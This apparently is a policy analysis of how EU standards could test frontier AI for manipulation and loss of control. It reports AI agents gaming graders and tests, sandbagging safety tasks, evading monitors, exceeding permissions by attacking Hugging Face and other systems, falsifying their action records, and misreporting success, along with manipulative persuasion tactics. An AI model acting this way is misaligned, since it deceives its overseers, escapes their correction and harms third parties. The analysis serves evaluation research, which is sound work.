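Even among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users in the covert conversations rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

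A determined company might achieve a larger effect than the one in this experiment, because the hidden instruction was deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. But the effect could be even smaller in a heated election, because the experiment used a topic on which few people have firm views.

Both kinds of experiment are needed to judge large-scale influence, because

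average shift across all users = share of users who have a persuasive conversation × average shift among those users

If an open conversation shifts support by 21 points, about 5% of users would need to have one for average support to move by 1 point. A laboratory experiment can estimate the size of the shift. The share of users who have such conversations depends on how people use the product, so a provider can learn it only after release, and may never learn it if others download the model and run it themselves.

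Velez and colleagues conclude that future evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people. They also suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time to detect a new political slant. Testing before release cannot address this risk, because a company could add a hidden instruction after its model passes.

### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

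With the same 80% power and 5% error rate as in the biology example, the standard formula for comparing two averages is

people per group ≈ 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (shift)²

Suppose the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's ratings differ, is 25 on a 100-point scale. To detect a 1-point shift, an experiment needs 2 × 7.85 × 625 ÷ 1, or about 9,800 people per group.

| Shift to detect | Comparable result | People per group |
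|---|---|---|
| 14 points | One conversation with a persuasive AI model | 50 |
| 2 points | What remained of that effect months later | 2,450 |
| 1 point | Roughly the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion | 9,800 |

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for people's first ratings. If r is the correlation between first and final ratings, the required number of people falls to (1 − r²) times the original. With a correlation of 0.9, 1,900 people per group would be enough to detect a 1-point shift. Such an adjustment helps explain how Velez and colleagues could estimate such a small effect with about 2,600 people at the end of the study.

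Drafters of a standard would have to decide what size of effect matters before setting a minimum sample size. A test with 50 people per group would be adequate for finding a 14-point effect but almost useless for finding a 1-point effect. As with biological uplift, a rule that accepted "no significant effect" would reward a provider for recruiting too few people.

The smaller effect may matter more, because a 1-point shift across an electorate of ten million is 100,000 votes, while a 14-point shift among a few hundred people is unlikely to decide a national election. But the smaller effect is much harder to test before a release. Developers usually have a few days or weeks, which could be enough for a single-conversation experiment, but the trial by Velez and colleagues took 12 weeks of chatbot use.

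### Counting manipulative replies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people to study how a model, Gemini 3 Pro, persuades. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

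The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second language model counted them in the conversations about public policy. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model outperformed the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already held. On health, it changed more people's minds than the other version did. The other version was also worse than the cards at strengthening existing views on health.

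A standard therefore could not infer the effect of manipulative cues from their number, or their number from their effect. It could require providers to measure both, but a provider could easily game the count by training its model to avoid the eight cues on the list while the model learned others. The automated judge would also need more work, because the researchers validated it only for conversations about public policy.

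Simulated tests such as MakeMePay and OpenDeception replace the human participant with another AI model. A provider can run them many times on every new model without risk to anyone, so they would suit the cheap first screening that Vanschoren proposed.

When one model persuades another in a test, that may be weak evidence that it can persuade people. The score also depends on which model plays the victim, since the same persuader would look less dangerous against a more suspicious one. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in the conversations they generated artificially than in the real ones, probably because simulated participants behave differently. Drafters could use simulated tests to decide which models need an experiment with people, but they would first have to show that the two kinds of result are correlated. Most of the benchmark questions that Bench-2-CoP assigned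 to manipulation do not simulate an attempt to persuade.

### What researchers may not test, and where they have tested

It would be unethical to cause serious harm just to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, the supplements and the organisations participants could donate to. Participants believed their bonus payments were at stake, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. The losses were at most a few dollars, so the results do not show whether the model could persuade someone to give up a medical treatment or invest their life savings.

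A tester can let a model destroy a copy of a company's network to measure cyber offence, but cannot copy an election to measure manipulation. Researchers can observe small effects in experiments and look for large ones in real events, but there they cannot easily separate the influence of AI from everything else that changes people's minds. The Save the Children experiment partly avoids the problem, because the behaviour was real and the outcome benefited a charity. It shows that a model can persuade people to give money, but the result may not apply to fraud, where victims might be more suspicious or more vulnerable.

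Results also differ between countries. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants in Britain, the United States and India. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. Most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. The researchers warn that findings from one region may not apply to another.

This is a problem for a European standard, because none of the three large studies took place in an EU country, although Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on voters that included Poland. The EU has 24 official languages, and a model may be more persuasive in some than in others. The automated judge would need to be validated separately in each language, especially since the judges in the international agent exercise were too lenient in most of the languages tested.

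A provider could not run a full experiment in every member state before each release. A standard might require tests in a few countries that differ in language and political culture, and rotate the countries over time. Nobody has yet shown how many countries would be enough.

### Why OpenAI and Google chose different thresholds

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its "research categories", which cover risks that need more study.

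OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. The last seems most likely, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was one of the most valuable parts of the original framework and that other companies should add it to theirs. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

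In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. The company told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025) that it had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) later linked the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues to this threshold.

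The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. The framework does not put a number on "substantially", so two companies could disagree about whether an effect of 14 points that fades within a year qualifies.

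OpenAI has since had to return to harmful manipulation, which it includes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document describing how the company meets the EU Code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to a new model, although the company was already preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

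That document sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring models after release may be a better response than testing them beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four risks.

The companies disagree mainly over whether a test before release is useful enough to justify a threshold. Both consider the science immature, and neither has published a numerical limit. Google also accepts that manipulation causes harm more slowly than some other risks and that society can defend itself, so it recommends against very costly security measures.

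OpenAI's argument is strongest for influence operations that run on its own service. OpenAI can see many accounts sending similar requests, which no laboratory test would reveal, and the study by Velez and colleagues supports the idea that exposure matters as much as ability. But monitoring does not work for a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. It also leaves open who would notice manipulation by the provider itself. Tests before release and outside audits work better in those cases.

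### A draft standard on AI-enhanced nudging

Standards bodies are already working on a related subject, AI-enhanced nudging. A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options are presented, for example by making one of them the default. CEN and CENELEC deleted a first European project on AI-enhanced nudging in 2022. Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* lists an international project registered in April 2024. European work restarted in March 2025, according to the German standards body DIN.

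The result is a draft, ISO/IEC 25029, which went out for enquiry in the summer of 2026. At this stage, national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The German enquiry ran from 3 July to 3 September, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The responsible European group belongs to JTC 21.

According to the scope in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the Greek standards body ELOT, the draft contains definitions, guidelines and requirements for designing responsible nudges, as well as processes and "key indicators", illustrated with examples from particular sectors. The British scope, in BSI's *Artificial intelligence. AI-enhanced nudging*, adds a "methodology". None of these descriptions mentions a threshold, an experiment to measure changes in belief or a method for estimating large-scale harm.

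The draft and the Code also cover different problems. The draft addresses organisations that build nudges into AI systems, such as a shopping assistant that highlights one product, while the Code covers what a general-purpose model could enable, including when a stranger misuses it. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish nudging from manipulation because a nudge changes how a choice is arranged and does not necessarily undermine a person's reasoning.

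The draft also would not give providers any legal protection as it stands. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation that the draft supports, so following the draft would not create a presumption of conformity. Its definitions could still help drafters of a later standard, and its progress shows that standards bodies can agree on process requirements for influencing people before anyone has settled how to measure the harm.

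### Is the science thin, or is only a threshold missing?

Research on persuasion has moved past the early stage at which Vanschoren placed the evaluation of manipulation in 2025. The experiments are larger than any biology trial, they observe people directly, and some measure what participants do with real money. Several groups use much the same design. On these points, persuasion research is ahead of biology, where a trial with 153 people counts as large.

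Agreeing on a definition of harm and a threshold at which providers must act would not fill the gaps in the evidence. Testers would still not know before release how many people will have persuasive conversations, what happens when those conversations continue for years, or how well results carry over to most EU countries. Even experiments of the same kind can give quite different results. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 standard deviations for an open conversation in their main study, but 0.56 with one model and 0.82 with another in a separate online experiment on the same policy.

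A threshold based on persuasiveness alone would also restrict models that persuade people in helpful ways. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Such a threshold would count this ability against a model, though few people would want its provider to make it worse at this. A better threshold would have to consider both how much a model influences people and whether it does so by deceptive or exploitative means, and researchers have not agreed on how to weigh the two. The risk that models deceive their own developers falls under loss of control.

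A standard could still prescribe a test method without setting a threshold. It could require a randomised experiment with a control group, a minimum number of participants and no artificial limit on the length of the model's replies. Providers would report the size of the effect, the share of false claims and the number of manipulative cues, with and without instructions to manipulate. After release, they would estimate how often such conversations occur.

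Under this approach, however, a provider could measure a 14-point effect, record it correctly, do nothing about it and still claim the presumption of conformity for its evaluation. Guidance could recommend the same experiments without conferring that presumption. The results would also give researchers the comparable figures for many models and several European countries that they would need to propose a defensible threshold.

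## Loss of control: abilities can be tested, tendencies much less so

The Code of Practice defines loss of control by its result: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model could bring this about only if it was able to, for example by working for long periods without help, getting round the people and software that watch it, or copying itself to computers its developers do not control. It would also have to do these things when it had the chance. As a rough calculation,

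expected cases per year = number of opportunities × share of opportunities in which the model tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Capability tests provide evidence about how likely a model is to succeed if it tries to do serious damage, and propensity tests about how often it tries. A provider can therefore argue either that its model is unable to do serious damage or that it would not try. As models become more capable, providers have to rely more on the second claim, which is much harder to test.

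### METR's time horizon

The best-established measure of ability in this field is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR has a collection of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

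probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is 50%.

METR put the horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If we set b to 1 for simplicity, GPT-5 would succeed in about 82% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 22% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, based on how long the task takes a person. Models usually finish several times faster. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

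METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It enlarged the collection in January 2026, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that relatively few tasks were beyond those models. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable. A standard could define a tier that begins at 16 hours, but it could not use the present tasks to distinguish between models above that point. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because someone has to pay professionals to spend days or weeks on each.

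METR also cannot say how short a task must be for a model to complete it dependably. If b is 1, GPT-5's horizon at 99% reliability would be 1/99 of its horizon at 50%, or less than a minute and a half. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many very short tasks, which are hard to design and time, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Each has a clear goal that a program can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. A model trying to escape oversight would have to deal with people who notice and react, so its time horizon probably overstates how large a project of that kind it could complete.

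### Copying itself and doing AI research

Other tests cover specific abilities listed in the Code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests self-replication by placing models in scenarios where they could escape and acquire resources. For uncontrolled AI research, it examines how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools. Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. METR also assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

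These tests share the main advantages of cyber tests. Testers can give a model an isolated set of computers and check whether a working copy of it appears on another machine. Companies have also begun to set thresholds for such abilities. For example, OpenAI's framework for the EU Code has three tiers for loss of control.

But being able to do something does not show that a model would do it. A low score is more useful than a high one, because a provider whose model fails these tests by a wide margin has good reason to think the model could not escape control alone. Old tests could therefore let providers of weaker models skip some expensive evaluations, as with The Last Ones in cyber offence. Vanschoren warns against relying on this too heavily, since a model of modest general ability can still have dangerous tendencies. He recommends using safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter" to find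 them.

An argument from inability also holds only if the model did its best. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Misleadingly low scores in biology and cyber usually come from poor elicitation, but in loss-of-control tests they can come from the model's own tendencies, so these capability tests are not fully independent of propensity.

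### Giving a model the chance to misbehave

Testers usually measure propensity by giving a model an ordinary task with a forbidden shortcut available. They do not tell the model to misbehave, and they record how often it takes the shortcut.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly. Its tasks have several steps, and an agent can skip a check, infer the answer from nearby information, or tamper with the functions that score its work. Thaman tested 13 models from four developers, and a Claude model had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0%.

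The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its existing hacking tasks to measure how often models cheat. Each task has rules about which systems the model may attack, so the testers could count violations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers other than the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. Cheating did not become clearly more or less common as models became more capable, so AISI suspects that it depends heavily on how each developer trains its models.

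Cheating can be measured only if it is detected. AISI found that asking the models was not enough, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, since they often cheated without mentioning it. AISI therefore had another language model review the full record of each run. Because that monitor may miss cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a similar warning about its own searches for cheating in old test records.

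The broadest comparison comes from the security start-up Gray Swan, which launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking test covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

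| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank it reliably against models with similar scores but easily narrow enough to separate it from Grok 4.7.

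Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it doesn't show whether cheating is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled the model's main use, its users would see cheating in far more than 0.8% of runs.

Gray Swan lists this test under loss of control, but cheating on a task is not the same as escaping human direction. A model that deletes a colleague's file has exceeded its permissions, but its users can still switch it off. The test is a valid measure of loss of control only if minor cheating and serious resistance have a common cause, such as a tendency to put the score ahead of what people want. A common cause is plausible, but cheating rates alone cannot establish it.

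### Do different tests rank models alike?

If two tests of the same tendency rank models differently, a provider could choose the one that favors its own models. Published results give little reason to expect such tests to agree.

In September 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested the model in simulated cyber evaluations to see whether it would attack systems outside its assignment. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In 29.2% of the simulations, it attacked open-source software that other people rely on, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

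The two results can both be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version, and OpenAI may have improved its behaviour. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such activity and looked for one serious kind of misconduct in a cyber setting, while Gray Swan used ordinary tasks. The published figures don't show whether the results differ because the model improved or because the tests were different.

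| Test | What the model was doing | Misbehaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks with rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs across five models |
| AISI, September 2026 | Simulated hacking tasks | 29.2% of simulations for GPT-6 Astra |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks for agents | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs across 20 models |
| Thaman | Tool-based tasks with shortcuts | From 0% upwards across 13 models |

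Even the order of the developers changes from test to test. In AISI's July tests, an Anthropic model had the lowest rate and an OpenAI model the highest, while OpenAI's models took the first four places on Gray Swan's list, though the models were again from different generations. Until several laboratories run the same versions of the same models on all these tests and calculate how far the rankings agree, a standard has no good basis for naming one test of cheating instead of another.

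### Whose preferences a model follows

A model may cheat rarely because it follows its developers' wishes, or because it has learned that the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) penalises cheating. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but they would behave differently if the grader were absent or easy to fool.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate the influence of what a grader rewards from that of what a developer's leadership wants. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership valued finishing the task. Both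 copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If only the leadership's wishes mattered to a model, the copy that believed the leadership valued honesty should have kept its promises more often.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which rewarded the model for outputs that scored well. The run included no safety training.

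| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader much more closely. Each rate is based on about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the change. A second experiment used trivial choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, in 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader again generally rose during training, though not equally in every evaluation. When the documents described a conflict between two parties, neither of them a grader, the results changed little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to whatever it had read.

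The method also detected a tendency the researchers knew was there. When they applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that someone else had trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

Few other propensity tests can show the cause of a model's behaviour, and fewer have passed a check of this kind. Its use in a standard is limited because the tester has to retrain the model. An outside laboratory needs the weights or the provider's help to do this, and the tested copy is no longer quite the model that the provider will release. The training documents themselves seem to have changed the model's behaviour. Both copies of the earlier version broke their promises less often after training on them, probably because the documents contained so much about honesty. The o3 versions also had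 no safety training, so the percentages do not describe any product on the market.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose a provider tests a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no case in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this probability is 5%:

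(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 runs, the misbehavior rate p is about 1%. At that rate, a model would misbehave 100,000 times in ten million sessions, a total that a popular model can reach quickly.

| Runs without a single case | Highest rate still possible | Cases at that rate in ten million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
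| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A provider could afford thousands of runs of short chats, but long tasks cost more. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy cyber range was $168. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and three million would cost about $500 million.

The acceptable rate of misbehavior depends on how serious it is. Users may put up with an agent that exaggerates its success once in a thousand sessions, but one that disables its own monitoring once in a million sessions might be unacceptable. No practical number of test runs would reveal behavior that rare.

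The real bound is usually worse than the formula suggests, for reasons that can be worked out in the same way:

- If the provider divides 300 clean runs equally among 25 scenarios, each scenario gets 12. A model could misbehave in up to 22% of runs in any one of them and still produce this result.
- If the monitor catches only half of all cases, the possible rate across all runs doubles to about 2%.
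- If the runs come in 30 groups of ten, and the agents in each group all behave alike, they contain only as much information as 30 runs. The possible rate is then nearly 10%.

Agents in a group do behave alike. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the cheat had been accepted, 94% of teammates who saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

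Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem with no record of earlier cheating, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A provider that tests agents one at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating correctly and still be badly wrong about the rate when customers run them in teams. A standard would have to require tests of groups and count each group, not each agent, as one observation.

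### When the model recognises the test

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they do not help if the model behaves differently in tests. This is the problem of evaluation awareness. The rate that a tester observes is

observed rate = share of tests recognised × rate in recognised tests + share not recognised × rate in the others

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, testers will observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs. With 300 runs, they have a better than even chance of seeing none at all. A million runs would give them a very precise estimate, but it would still be a tenth of the rate in real use. To correct it, they would need to know how often the model recognises a test and how it behaves when it does not, and the second is what they were trying to measure.

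Research from 2025 and 2026 shows this is a practical problem. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and others, which found that good behaviour learned in training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. In their own tests, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%, so some of this behaviour left no trace in the written reasoning.

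Models can also recognise tests of this tendency. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model recognised a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership for that reason. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test. Partly for this reason, the researchers instil beliefs through training instead of stating them in the instructions, which is more likely to make a capable model suspicious. They suggest that the technique could also help test other tendencies.

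Counting how often a model mentions testing in its reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it suspects a test, and a model that mentions a test may not behave differently because of it. Researchers can sometimes find signs of unspoken reasoning about graders in a model's internal activity, but a standard could hardly require this yet. It could require a provider to run realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same scenario and report the difference in the model's behaviour. A large difference would be a clear warning, but a small one would be ambiguous because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

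### The incidents of 2026

Real incidents provide an outside check on the tests. The best documented one began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

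These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined in anyway. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications.

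The evidence has limits. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material. OpenAI could also remove confidential information before publication. But the investigators had access to raw records, took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and said they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions.

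For several days, hundreds of agents pursued a project that OpenAI had neither requested nor allowed. Their activity had largely died down by the end of 13 July, so this was not a model that nobody could ever shut down. The agents were originally trying to pass the test by any means, which is the tendency that reward hacking tests are designed to detect. The incident is therefore the best available evidence that cheating in tests and loss of control are connected.

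There have been other incidents. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites during evaluations and internal use. In September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases, summarised in *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (Slashdot, 2026). At AISI, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

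Testers had repeatedly seen this kind of behaviour in earlier evaluations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from before the attack, includes 25 cases in which agents both exceeded their permissions and deceived someone. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. Eighteen of the catalogue's cases came from METR's own capability evaluations.

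The catalogue contains no case in which agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case in it. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI made that conclusion less reassuring. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning that might be the last. Testers had mostly studied agents one at a time, but the agents in July did things together that none could have done alone. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads appeared four months later.

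Two of the incidents also suggest an easy addition to propensity tests, which is to include tasks that cannot be solved. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of its agents such tasks, and these were usually the agents that started looking for ways to cheat. AISI's model also faced an impossible task, because of a mistake in the set-up. Unsolvable tasks are normally a fault in a capability test, but in a propensity test they show what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly. A standard could therefore require every set of propensity tasks to include some that are unsolvable.

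AISI simulated supply-chain attacks in direct response to the summer's incidents. Testers can turn one incident into a test for the next model within a couple of months, much faster than a European standard could be revised. But such tests cover what has already gone wrong, and a new kind of failure may look quite different.

### The case that tendencies can be measured

A good deal of evidence supports the view that propensity is ready for a standard. Gray Swan's scores for the best and worst models differ by a factor of nearly 80, which is too large to be noise. Højmark and colleagues can show why a model behaves as it does, and have checked their method on a model with a known fault. Vaid's experiments were larger than any of the persuasion studies and, like the best of those, were preregistered.

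Above all, researchers can observe real use, where there is no test for a model to recognise. Few measurements of the four risks observe the behaviour in question so directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert. If the sessions were independent, the margin of error on a rate of 2% would be only about 0.3 percentage points.

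All this evidence, however, concerns misbehaviour that is fairly minor and common enough to count easily. The Code is concerned with large-scale harm, which could result from something a model does once in a million sessions. Studying real use helps with evaluation awareness, but finding no serious cases in 8,600 sessions would still be compatible with about 3,500 in ten million. As with persuasion, a provider can study real use only once people have the model, and may never see that use if others run the model themselves.

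A legal test would also give developers a strong reason to train their models until they passed. Højmark and colleagues explain that a model that acts mainly to get a high score can learn what graders reward in a particular kind of test and otherwise stay the same. Its cheating rate would fall and its provider would gain legal protection, but its behaviour in untested situations might be no better.

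A bad result on a propensity test is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model cheats in half its runs, its provider has a problem, whatever the confidence interval and whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. If it cheats in 0.8% of runs, it may be trustworthy, or it may have detected the tests, or the scenarios may have missed the situations in which it misbehaves. Propensity tests are already good enough to justify requiring a provider to investigate or add safeguards. But a pass mark in a harmonised standard would tend to release providers from those duties, and the tests are not good enough to justify that.

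Drafters could still set rules for how providers run and report such tests. They could require providers to include impossible tasks and groups of agents, state the number of independent runs in each scenario, measure how many cases their monitors miss, and publish the highest rate of misbehavior consistent with the results instead of reporting that they found nothing. A provider with 300 clean runs would then have to report that its model might misbehave in up to 1% of sessions like those it tested, and explain what would limit the damage if it did.

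## How EU law allows a standard to cover only some risks

Under EU law, a harmonised standard can cover part of a legal duty, and a provider that follows it gets the presumption of conformity for that part only. A standard therefore does not have to treat the four risks alike, but splitting it by risk is slightly awkward because the AI Act has no separate duty for each risk.

### What Articles 40 and 55 allow

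Article 40 sets the general rule, which RGPD's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* reproduces as amended in 2026. A model that conforms to "harmonised standards or parts thereof" is presumed to comply with the AI Act "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider can therefore rely on only part of a standard, but even a provider that follows all of it gets no presumption of conformity for duties the standard does not cover. Article 55(2) repeats the words "to the extent" for providers of models with systemic risk.

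The Commission can also request a standard that covers only some risks. Article 40 obliges it to request standards for "all requirements" on high-risk AI systems, but for general-purpose models, legislators left out "all" and added "as applicable". Nothing in the article rules out a request limited to, for example, cyber offence and biological weapons.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the July 2026 amendments, left these rules unchanged. It added a paragraph to Article 40 on products that fall under both the AI Act and other product laws, but did not change Article 55. It also reworded Article 43, under which some manufacturers can assess a product containing high-risk AI without an outside body, but only if the standards or common specifications they applied cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. General-purpose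 models need no such assessment before release, so an incomplete standard does not put their providers at a similar disadvantage.

The list of four risks comes from the Code of Practice, not Article 55, so a standard on cyber offence would cover only part of the Article 55 duty to evaluate. The words "to the extent" seem broad enough to allow this, since they set no minimum share. But the standard's drafters would have to define for themselves which part it covers.

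### Marking the boundary in an annex

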